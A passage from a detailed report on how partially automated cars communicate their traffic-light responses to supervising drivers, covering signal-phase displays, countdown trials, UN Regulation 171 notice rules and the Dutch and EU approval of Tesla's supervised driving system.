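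This is only a prediction. The Twente drivers used the system for about 45 minutes, and the four test drives in Toronto lasted about 24 minutes in total, so neither experiment could measure how months of correct notices affect a driver's attention. To measure that, an experiment would have to record how often drivers compare the notice with the light, and then give them a wrong notice long after they had got used to the system.

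Designers could reduce the problem by showing routine notices silently and using sounds only when the software has some evidence of a conflict, such as a map that shows a light the camera hasn't found, so that sounds stay rare enough for drivers to notice. However, if the software misread a signal confidently, it would still show only the silent notice, and a driver who had learned to wait for sounds might miss it. The alert group in Toronto behaved in much this way.

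A notice that needs an answer, as in Tesla's older junction feature, is harder to ignore, though drivers may still confirm out of habit.

### How far the Level 3 results apply to a supervising driver

The two-stage and countdown experiments, and the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, all concern Level 3. Drivers therefore used part of the warning time to look up from a game or a book and reach for the wheel, so 5 or 7 s is not a recommendation for traffic lights at Level 2. A supervising driver who has started to use a phone may need as long as a Level 3 driver, although the system is designed on the assumption that they won't need that long.

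Long notice is also less practical at a signal. A broken-down truck will still be there in 15 s, but a traffic light may change in that time. The car might announce that it will drive on, which is correct at that moment, and then have to stop. At 50 km/h, the car covers 208 m in 15 s, and even 7 s of notice has to be given 97 m before the point where the car will act. If the notices often changed, drivers would find them harder to trust and would ignore them more easily.

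The general pattern is more likely to apply. A later response can leave a larger margin at Level 2 too, if the notice comes early enough.

The cars in the Level 3 experiments also detected the obstacle and alerted the driver to take over. A car that has misread a red light would have nothing to trigger such an alert.

The Toronto and Twente results are more directly relevant because those drivers were supervising. He and colleagues note that their alerts might make the car look like a Level 3 system, but that drivers still had to monitor the road because the alerts came only when a conflict began.

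## In-car displays of the signal's phase

The warnings in the previous section depend on the car's own sensors, so the car may give no warning when its software misreads a red light with high confidence. But a traffic signal can transmit its state to the car. A *traffic-light assistant* uses this information to show the driver the next signal's current color, or the color it will be when the car arrives.

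Developers have mostly designed these assistants to save fuel and smooth traffic for people who drive themselves. In all the experiments below, the participants worked the pedals and decided whether to stop, so none of them supervised an automated car.

### How the signal's state reaches the car

The *signal controller*, a computer at the junction, switches the lamps, so it has their current state without having to detect it. A roadside radio unit broadcasts *signal phase and timing* data, which consists of this state and the time left until it changes. A receiver in the car picks up the broadcast. The data can also travel over the mobile phone network.

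Rittger (2015), in *Driving Behaviour and Driver Assistance at Traffic Light Intersections*, a dissertation at the University of Würzburg, describes an assistant developed with the carmaker Opel. It works in four steps:

1. The signal transmits its current state, how long that state and the next one will last, and the GPS track of each lane.
2. The car compares its own GPS position with these tracks to find the signal for its lane.
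3. From the car's speed and its distance to the stop line, the software calculates what the light will show on arrival.
4. The display recommends a speed or an action, such as coasting, and the software recalculates this five times a second.

The radio can reach up to 1,000 m, depending on buildings and bends, but Rittger considers 400 m a reasonable range in a city. At 50 km/h, a car takes 29 s to cover that distance to the stop line.

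One likely error is that the system mistakes which lane the car is in. If lanes are about 3.7 m wide, a position error of 4 m can make the car appear to be in the next lane, and the display may then show the green arrow for a turn the driver isn't making.

Signals that adapt to traffic cause a different problem, because the controller may not be able to predict how long a light will stay green. The Federal Highway Administration's *Investigation of Key Automated Vehicle Human Factors Safety Issues Related to Infrastructure* (2025) describes this at a junction in Merrifield, Virginia, where the timing depends on how many vehicles are waiting. An experimental in-car countdown there jumped by 5 to 15 units each second and usually settled only when 10 to 14 s remained. At 50 km/h, a car 10 s from the stop line is still 139 m away, so the countdown would often settle before the car has to brake.

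The connection can also fail. The Virginia researchers discarded 83 of 912 approaches, or 9%, because the signal data was missing or unreliable. Some of the data they collected for a separate part of the study showed the light going straight from red to yellow.

Delay matters most around a phase change. If the message arrives one second late, the display still shows green for the first second of yellow, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m. The time remaining is usually a forecast, but the current phase is already set in the controller. The display can therefore show the wrong phase because a message is late or applies to the wrong lane, but not because a queue of traffic is unpredictable.

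### When drivers want to know

Rittger first studied drivers without an assistant, in a simulator. They began to prepare for the light about 150 m away. They took their foot off the accelerator on about half of the approaches to a light that stayed green, probably in case it changed.

Eye trackers can record when drivers look at a light, but people also look at things without needing information from them, and can notice a bright lamp without looking straight at it. Rittger therefore developed the *Masking Action Relevant Stimuli* (MARS) method. The simulator covered the lamps, and drivers could press a button on the steering wheel as often as they liked to reveal them for 0.8 s at a time. Each press was a deliberate request for the signal's state.

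Twelve drivers made 40 approaches with masked lamps and 40 with ordinary lamps and an eye tracker. They looked at the ordinary lamps more often than they pressed the button, but both measures changed in the same direction from one situation to another. Drivers wanted less information when:

- the light had already changed during the approach, which made another change unlikely
- they were following another car, whose behaviour gave them a clue
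- fog hid the light until they were about 120 m away.

Drivers requested the information more often as the car approached the signal, and requests peaked 20 to 30 m before the stop line. Cars waiting at red stopped in that section, which gave their drivers much longer to press the button, so the peak doesn't mean that drivers first need the information there.

A supervising driver might want to know the signal's state at different times from someone who is driving, because a supervisor needs it to check the car's response rather than to choose one. That might be, perhaps, just before the car should start braking. Researchers could test this by masking the signal's lamps while an automated car drives. They could also mask a display of the car's intent to find out when supervisors want to know its plan.

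### How the assistant changed driving and glances

In another simulator experiment, Rittger tested eight versions of the display on 32 drivers. Every version showed the current colour of the light. The versions differed in whether they also showed a recommended speed, a recommended action, or information about the signal's phase. The phase information consisted of a countdown over the last 8 s and an arrow marking the colour the driver would meet on arrival.

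Drivers ranked the version with all three additions highest, and generally preferred versions with phase information. But they followed the assistant's target speed most closely when they had both a recommended speed and a recommended action. Phase information helped drivers understand advice that could otherwise seem wrong, such as a recommendation to drive at 50 km/h towards a light that was still red.

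The additions appear to have prevented some violations. When the light changed from green to red about 50 m ahead, drivers went through by speeding or running the red light in 10 of 64 approaches with the basic display, compared with 6 of 448 with the other seven versions combined. The basic display showed the correct colour, which drivers could also see through the windscreen, so the benefit seems to have come from telling them what the light was about to do or what they should do about it.

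They also looked at the instrument cluster more, going from about 7 glances per approach averaging 0.65 s with the basic display to 11 averaging 0.80 s with all three additions. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 5 s and 9 s per approach, including glances at the speedometer.

Rittger judged every version of the display safe because 85% of the glance durations were below the 1.5 s limit in an international standard. But these durations are averages for each approach, so some single glances were longer. In a final test, an emergency vehicle crossed the junction while the driver's light was green. Five of 17 drivers with the basic display hit it, as did 4 of 15 with the full display. These results don't suggest that the full display was more distracting than the basic one, but the groups were too small to rule it out.

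Rittger found that drivers followed the assistant's advice less when they expected to annoy the people behind them. Rittger also describes an earlier experiment by Mühlbacher in which groups of four drove in a line. The groups reported the most anger when only two of the four drivers had an assistant. Drivers without one sometimes couldn't understand why the car ahead was slowing for a green light.

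A supervising driver could be puzzled in the same way. The Federal Highway Administration's *Optimizing Vehicle Trajectories at Fixed-Time Traffic Signal Intersections Using Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) describes vehicles that use broadcast signal timing to slow down automatically before a light turns yellow. To a driver who doesn't know the timing, this looks like needless braking at a green light, and the natural reaction is to press the accelerator. A message such as "red in 4 s" would explain the braking.

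### The countdown trial in Virginia

Countdown timers have made drivers in simulators more likely to stop. In an experiment by van Haperen and co-workers, which the Federal Highway Administration cites, 28% of drivers stopped without a timer, 54% with a timer that showed all the remaining time, and 70% with one that showed only the last 3 s.

The Virginia study tested a countdown on a real road in May and June 2023. Fifty-seven people drove an instrumented car through the Merrifield junction 16 times each, on side roads with a 25 mph limit. Thirty had a countdown on a screen in the centre of the dashboard, and for the other 27 the screen was blank. The approach began about 150 m before the stop line:

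| What the light did | Measurement | Blank screen | Countdown | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed green | Change in speed during the approach | −4.8 mph | −0.5 mph | Yes |
| Was already yellow or red | Speed at the start of the approach | 25.5 mph | 21.5 mph | Yes |
| Was already yellow or red | Acceleration at the start of the approach | −0.06 m/s² | −0.26 m/s² | Yes |
| Changed from green to yellow | Change in speed after the light changed | −11.0 mph | −14.3 mph | No |
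| Turned green while the car waited | Acceleration when the light changed | 0.99 m/s² | 1.42 m/s² | Yes |

Drivers with the countdown slowed earlier for red and held their speed better at green. They also accelerated more often just before the light turned green, which could be dangerous if a pedestrian was still crossing.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Found In-Vehicle Signal Countdown Timer Reduced Mean Speed by 15 Percent* (2025) presents the same results as a sign of better awareness and safety. It reports that deceleration increased by 316%, but only from a barely noticeable 0.06 m/s² to a gentle 0.26 m/s². Changes in speed and deceleration don't measure crashes, violations or what drivers understood.

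Drivers with the countdown looked at the screen more. When the light stayed green, 11.6% of their recorded eye fixations were on the screen, compared with 4.5% for the other group. The share of fixations outside the car was similar in both groups.

#### Why the trial couldn't settle what happens at yellow

The researchers expected the countdown to make drivers more likely to stop at yellow and less likely to brake hard. The light changed from green to yellow in 55 of the approaches they analysed. Drivers stopped in all but one of these, an approach without a countdown. Because drivers almost always stopped, the researchers couldn't tell whether the countdown affected their decision to stop.

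The countdown did not clearly reduce hard braking either. The published averages correspond to one instance of braking harder than 2.7 m/s² in 39 approaches without the countdown and three in 16 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The Federal Highway Administration says its findings support the expectation about yellow lights, but that support comes from drivers' behavior at lights that were already yellow or red.

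The study also set out to test whether automated shuttles respond to yellow more consistently than people. Researchers had recorded a battery-powered shuttle running at less than 10 mph at the same junction in 2021. The light changed from green to yellow in only seven of the 77 usable approaches. The human drivers varied too little for a proper comparison, and the researchers say they couldn't test the question systematically.

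The report compared how often shuttles and people crossed after arriving at a green light. Because the shuttle was much slower, the report used models to estimate how people would behave at the shuttle's speed and how the shuttle would behave at theirs. The differences weren't statistically significant. The report concludes that people tended to cross more often at both speeds, but its own figures for the higher speed show the opposite: people crossed in 34 of 54 approaches and the modelled shuttle in all 6. The faster shuttle's consistency was built into the model, whose rules made it continue whenever the light was green at its decision point.

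### A second source for a supervised car

A phase display shows a supervising driver what the light will do, whereas an intent display shows the car's planned action. From the phase display, the driver can work out what the car should do, but not whether it will do it.

A countdown can still help with a late yellow light. If a car is 100 m from the line at 50 km/h and the countdown shows 4 s of green left, the light will turn yellow when the car is about 44 m away. The driver has those four seconds to get a foot over the brake. The drivers in the Padua simulator had no such notice, and nobody appears to have repeated that experiment with a countdown.

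The broadcast could be more valuable to the car than to the driver. If the camera detects a green light but the broadcast indicates red for the same lane, the software has evidence of an error and can alert the driver or plan to stop.

The software can run the check well before the car should brake. If it finds the conflict when the car is 100 m from the line and travelling at 50 km/h, the driver has 6.2 s before the last chance to stop, instead of the 2.5 s in the earlier example. Waiting one second to make sure the conflict isn't just a delayed message would still leave 5.2 s.

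The number of errors this check would catch depends on how reliable the broadcast is and whether the two sources fail independently. If a camera misreads 100 of a million red lights, and the broadcast is unusable on 9% of approaches, as in Virginia, the check catches 91 of the 100 errors, provided the failures are unrelated. A permanent installation might be more reliable than Virginia's experimental one, but the check can't work at junctions without a transmitter. The Federal Highway Administration reports that one carmaker's signal information service covered more than 10,000 junctions in over 30 US cities by March 2020, but doesn't say whether the data was reliable enough for such a check.

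Camera and broadcast failures may be related. If the car uses the same wrong lane position to choose both the lamp in the camera image and the entry in the broadcast, both can show green for a lane the car isn't in. A better design would work out the lane separately for each source. The broadcast also adds little when the software has read the red light correctly but still plans to drive through it.

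When the sources disagree, the car has to act before anyone knows which is right. The cautious choice is to treat the light as red if either source gives red. The car would then brake needlessly at some green lights, because the broadcast will sometimes be wrong, but the driver could cancel the stop with the accelerator, as in Tesla's older junction feature.

The broadcast could also help a driver who is looking at the screen instead of the road. If the icon comes from the broadcast and the camera misreads a red light, the screen shows a red icon next to a message that the car will drive on, and the driver can see the contradiction without looking up. This works only while the connection lasts. If the display then switched back to the camera's reading without showing the change, the driver would have no way to know that the icon was no longer an independent check.

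## The UN rule on telling the driver about planned manoeuvres

In the cases so far, a manufacturer or research team decided what the driver would see. In Europe, the law partly determines this. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets requirements that Level 2 systems must meet before an authority approves them. It calls such a system a *driver control assistance system* (DCAS).

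The regulation requires cars to announce certain turns and lane changes in advance. It has no equivalent rule for stopping at a red light or driving straight on at a green one.

### What the car must show

The original version, in force since September 2024, requires the car to inform or warn the driver about:

- whether the system is active or on stand-by
- a manoeuvre in progress, and certain manoeuvres it intends to start
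- anything the driver needs to do, such as taking control
- a *system boundary* that it has reached or detected ahead, meaning a limit of the conditions the system is designed for
- any failure it has detected.

These messages must be "unambiguous" and "timely", which resembles NHTSA's test that indications be accurate, conspicuous and timely. The regulation doesn't define "timely" in seconds for most of them. For example, a message about an approaching system boundary requires only "appropriate lead time".

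Messages must also encourage the driver to understand the system's "intended control outputs". Braking for a red light is a control output, so this requirement comes closest to demanding an intent display at a signal. But it doesn't specify what form the message should take or when it should appear, and a manufacturer could argue that a small drawing on the central screen is enough.

The car must continuously show the speed limit it has determined, so a driver can compare it with the roadside sign. No rule requires the car to show how it has read a traffic light.

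### Three ways to start a manoeuvre

The regulation divides manoeuvres by who starts them:

| Type | What happens | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands the manoeuvre without being asked | The car doesn't start it |
| Driver-confirmed | The car proposes the manoeuvre on a display and waits for the driver to agree | The car doesn't start it |
| System-initiated | The car gives notice and then starts the manoeuvre | The car goes ahead |

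A driver-confirmed manoeuvre works much like Tesla's older junction feature, in which the car stays at the line if an inattentive driver doesn't confirm. The car must give the driver enough time to confirm, and the manufacturer must explain its choice of timing to the approval authority. A system-initiated manoeuvre goes ahead unless the driver objects, so the driver's protection depends on noticing the announcement.

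The original version called for at least 3 seconds' notice of system-initiated manoeuvres "where possible". It left most of the other rules for these manoeuvres blank, marked "Reserved". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the countries that apply Regulation 171 later voted to remove references to system-initiated manoeuvres from this version because the references could be misread as permission. The 3-second rule was therefore probably removed too.

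The 01 series of amendments, which entered into force in September 2025, introduced provisions for these manoeuvres. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the proposal, which also allowed some systems to operate without asking the driver to hold the steering wheel.

A further revision, the draft 02 series, would permit system-initiated manoeuvres on more roads. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to hold it on all other roads, including city streets. ETSC describes these features as previously restricted, which suggests that the 01 series doesn't allow them in cities.

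A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body. According to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but said the wider permissions might bring these systems too close to automated driving, in which the driver no longer has to supervise.

### Stopping at red and driving off at green

Whether a car must announce its response to a traffic light depends on the definition of a *manoeuvre*. The original version of the regulation defines it as a change of trajectory that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the consolidated text of the 01 series, keeps this definition.

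A car that brakes for a red light stays in its lane and keeps its direction. So does a car that sets off straight ahead at green. Neither appears to be a manoeuvre, so the notice rules don't apply to them. Turning at the junction is one:

| Planned response | Does the rule demand advance notice? | What happens if the car misreads red as green? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a red light | No specific notice | The car doesn't plan a stop, so it has nothing to announce |
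| Driving straight on or setting off at green | No specific notice | Any voluntary notice looks the same as at a real green light |
| Turning at green | Yes, if the turn is driver-confirmed or system-initiated | The notice appears, but may not reveal that the car won't stop first |

From a message such as "turning left", the driver can't tell whether the car plans to wait for green or turn on red without stopping. The car also slows down for the turn, which at first looks like braking for the light. For the driver to learn from the message that the car is going to run the red light, it would have to include whether the car will stop before turning.

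The regulation separately requires that cars be designed to respond to traffic lights for their own lane. In the original version, this requirement is in a section on turns, roundabouts and similar manoeuvres, so it is unclear whether it applies to a car going straight on. The wording is also deliberately weaker than a plain "shall", which the regulation uses for requirements that a system must always meet. It uses "shall be designed to" for requirements that an authority can check more easily by examining the design than by measuring performance. A single missed red light therefore wouldn't prove that a car breaks the rule.

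#### Extending the 3-second rule to signals

Lawmakers could close the gap by treating driving through a signal as a manoeuvre. But 3 seconds' notice would be too short on some approaches and too long for a car waiting at the stop line.

At 50 km/h, a car is 42 m from the stop line 3 seconds before reaching it. In the earlier example, a gently braking car should have begun to slow 48 m from the line, so the notice would come about half a second after the driver could first see that something was wrong. The notice would help with a car that normally brakes later and harder. A driver who responds in 1.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² would then have about 0.5 s to spare, instead of being 0.2 s too late.

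For a stopped car, 3 seconds' notice would give the driver ample time to get a foot on the brake. However, the car usually can't predict when the light will turn green. If it waited for the green to begin its announcement, it would stand still for the first 3 seconds of every green phase, with traffic waiting behind. A car that received the signal's timing by radio could begin the announcement earlier. Without that, a shorter notice would be more practical, and even one second helps.

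#### Warnings about failures the car can detect

The regulation also requires warnings when the system fails or reaches a boundary, but only if the software detects the failure or boundary. A blocked or misaligned camera should trigger a warning, but the driver would get none if the software classified a red light as green with high confidence from a clear image.

Under the original version, the manufacturer must list any boundaries it has declared that the system can't detect, and justify to the authority why this doesn't make the system unsafe. The justification may well be that the driver is watching. Similarly, according to the regulation's introduction, systems may not be able to follow all traffic rules in every country, and the regulation relies on the driver's involvement to compensate.

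A requirement called *controllability* could help the driver more than the notice rules do. The driver must be able to intervene safely in the car's control actions, allowing for reaction time, even when a system failure causes them. Setting off against a red light is clearly a control action, but failing to brake is harder to classify because the car continues as before. If an authority applied the requirement to both, the manufacturer would have to show that a driver could stop the car in the 1.3 to 2.5 s calculated earlier, or provide an earlier cue.

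#### A driver who looks away while the car is stopped

The original version requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes. Above 10 km/h, the car must ask the driver to look at the road after at most 5 seconds of looking away. The rule doesn't count the dashboard or instrument panel as a place the driver needs to look, so reading an intent display there for too long would trigger the request. A display on the windscreen would fit this rule better.

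Because of the 10 km/h threshold, the car need not warn a driver who looks at a phone while stopped at a red light. If the car then sets off by mistake at 2 m/s², it takes 1.4 s to reach 10 km/h. In the earlier example, with crossing traffic 8 m ahead, the driver had to brake within about 2.5 s of the car moving. Even an alert at exactly 10 km/h would leave the driver only about 1.1 s to brake.

The regulation forbids the car from starting a manoeuvre when it detects that the driver isn't paying attention. Because of how the regulation defines a manoeuvre, this applies to a car that turns from the line, but apparently not to one that drives straight ahead.

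### How Tesla's system was approved in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, after testing it for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads. This was the system's first approval in Europe.

The approval combines Regulation 171 with exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules. Article 39 lets a member state approve technology for which the EU has no harmonised rules yet, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. The testing programme covered more than 1.6 million km on EU roads, 13,000 customer rides and 4,500 test-track scenarios.

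RDW's public explanation doesn't list the exemptions. Hands-off driving in cities is probably one of them, because ETSC says even the draft 02 series would require the driver to hold the wheel there during system-initiated manoeuvres. ETSC has asked RDW whether it applied the 01 series to everything the exemptions don't cover, and how far it took the 02 series into account.

RDW says the driver remains responsible and must be able to take the wheel immediately. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are available, and a driver who ignores repeated alerts temporarily loses access to the system. RDW says this strict monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance systems.

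The explanation doesn't mention how the car shows its planned responses, at traffic lights or anywhere else. RDW may have examined this, because Regulation 171 requires manufacturers' documentation to list and explain every message and signal. But the public can't tell from the explanation what notice European drivers get before the car stops or sets off.

The regulation's introduction acknowledges that driver monitoring can't directly detect when a driver's mind has wandered, and that drivers tend to supervise a system less when it performs better. In WardsAuto, Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the British vehicle assessor Thatcham Research, says of Tesla's system that drivers find it difficult to take over again after being less engaged for a long time.

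In June 2026, after the Dutch parliament questioned the minister responsible, RDW published more about its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had compared test cars running the system with recent Teslas without it. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* that RDW's own data experts repeated Tesla's statistical analysis.

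RDW also reported 24 million km of driving with no "relevant incidents". If this meant no red-light violations, the true rate would be very low, at most about one per 8 million km at the 95% confidence level. But the phrase may cover only crashes. It probably excludes errors that a driver corrected in time, which we would need to count to judge how often the car misreads a signal.

### The European vote

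Other countries can recognise the Dutch approval for their own roads. By late November 2026, eleven had done so: Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia.

EU-wide approval requires a vote by the member states in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The committee discussed the system in June and October without voting. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported on 25 November that the next discussion had moved to 15 December. The agenda allows a vote, but ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, describes one only as possible.

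At least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), from a French site for Tesla owners, calculates how far the existing supporters would get:

| Countries in favour | Number | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
| Those 12 and Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
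| Those 12, Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |

A country that allows the system at home doesn't have to vote for it in Brussels. Germany plans to back the proposal, but France is unwilling to authorise the system in its present form, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. If France voted against it, the 12 countries and Germany would need support from countries with another 17.9% of the population, nearly half of the remaining population.

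The public dispute has been mostly about speeding and driver attention. Sweden's transport administration objected to a setting that lets the car exceed the speed limit, and Tesla agreed with Germany to cap the excess at 10%, down from 50%. Tesla also dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry objected, and RDW approved "Tesla Assisted Driving" for the car's display and manual. A less misleading name may encourage drivers to watch the road, but it doesn't help them tell whether the car has recognised a particular red light.

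Accounts differ on what would happen if the proposal failed. RDW says that without a majority the approval would remain valid in the Netherlands, and other countries could still decide for themselves. The Danish road authority, as TechCentral.ie reports, says that the Dutch approval would lapse six months after a rejection, and that other countries' approvals based on it would be withdrawn. RDW may be describing a vote that falls short of a majority, and the Danish authority a formal refusal.

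### Approval before sale or investigation afterwards

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them once they are on the road. NHTSA therefore began examining FSD's behaviour at red lights after drivers had used it for years and crashes had injured people. RDW cautions that the American and European versions of the software aren't comparable, so data on one version, such as the US crashes or the Dutch mileage, can't establish how safe the other is.

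The best argument for approval before sale is that an authority can demand information and changes before the public is exposed to the risk. Regulation 171 requires applicants to submit a list of messages and signals with their application. NHTSA had to request similar information from Tesla after the crashes, then waited months to receive it. In Europe, the authority also tests software updates before release and can refuse them, according to TechCentral.ie.

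Approval tests can still miss rare errors. Suppose a car mishandles 1 signal in 10,000. It would have a 64% chance of passing all 4,500 track scenarios, even if every one involved a traffic light. Road testing is more informative because 1.6 million km, with one signal every 10 km, would include 160,000 signals and about 16 errors. An authority would learn of those errors only if the test drivers recorded every time they had to brake.

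In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC criticises a process in which a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities across the EU based on one country's approval.

An approval rule also covers only what its drafters anticipated. Regulation 171 has detailed requirements for announcing lane changes but none for announcing a stop at a red light. A defect investigation is not limited in this way, because NHTSA can ask whether the driver had adequate notice of any response that might break traffic law. The American approach also lets manufacturers introduce features sooner, and use in millions of cars can reveal errors that a test programme would miss. But other road users are exposed to those errors in the meantime, and NHTSA's case had produced no public conclusion after a year.

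Europe checks these systems after sale as well as before. Under the original version of Regulation 171, manufacturers must report any collision that injures someone seriously enough to need medical assistance, or that sets off an airbag or similar device, if the system was on within the previous 5 seconds. They must also report at least once a year on distance driven, system failures and other measures of safety.

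The required data doesn't include red lights run without a serious collision, or the number of times a driver braked to prevent one. An authority could ask the manufacturer for these figures, since the regulation lets the two agree on additional information. ETSC has asked RDW whether the regulation's monitoring and reporting requirements apply to Tesla's system.
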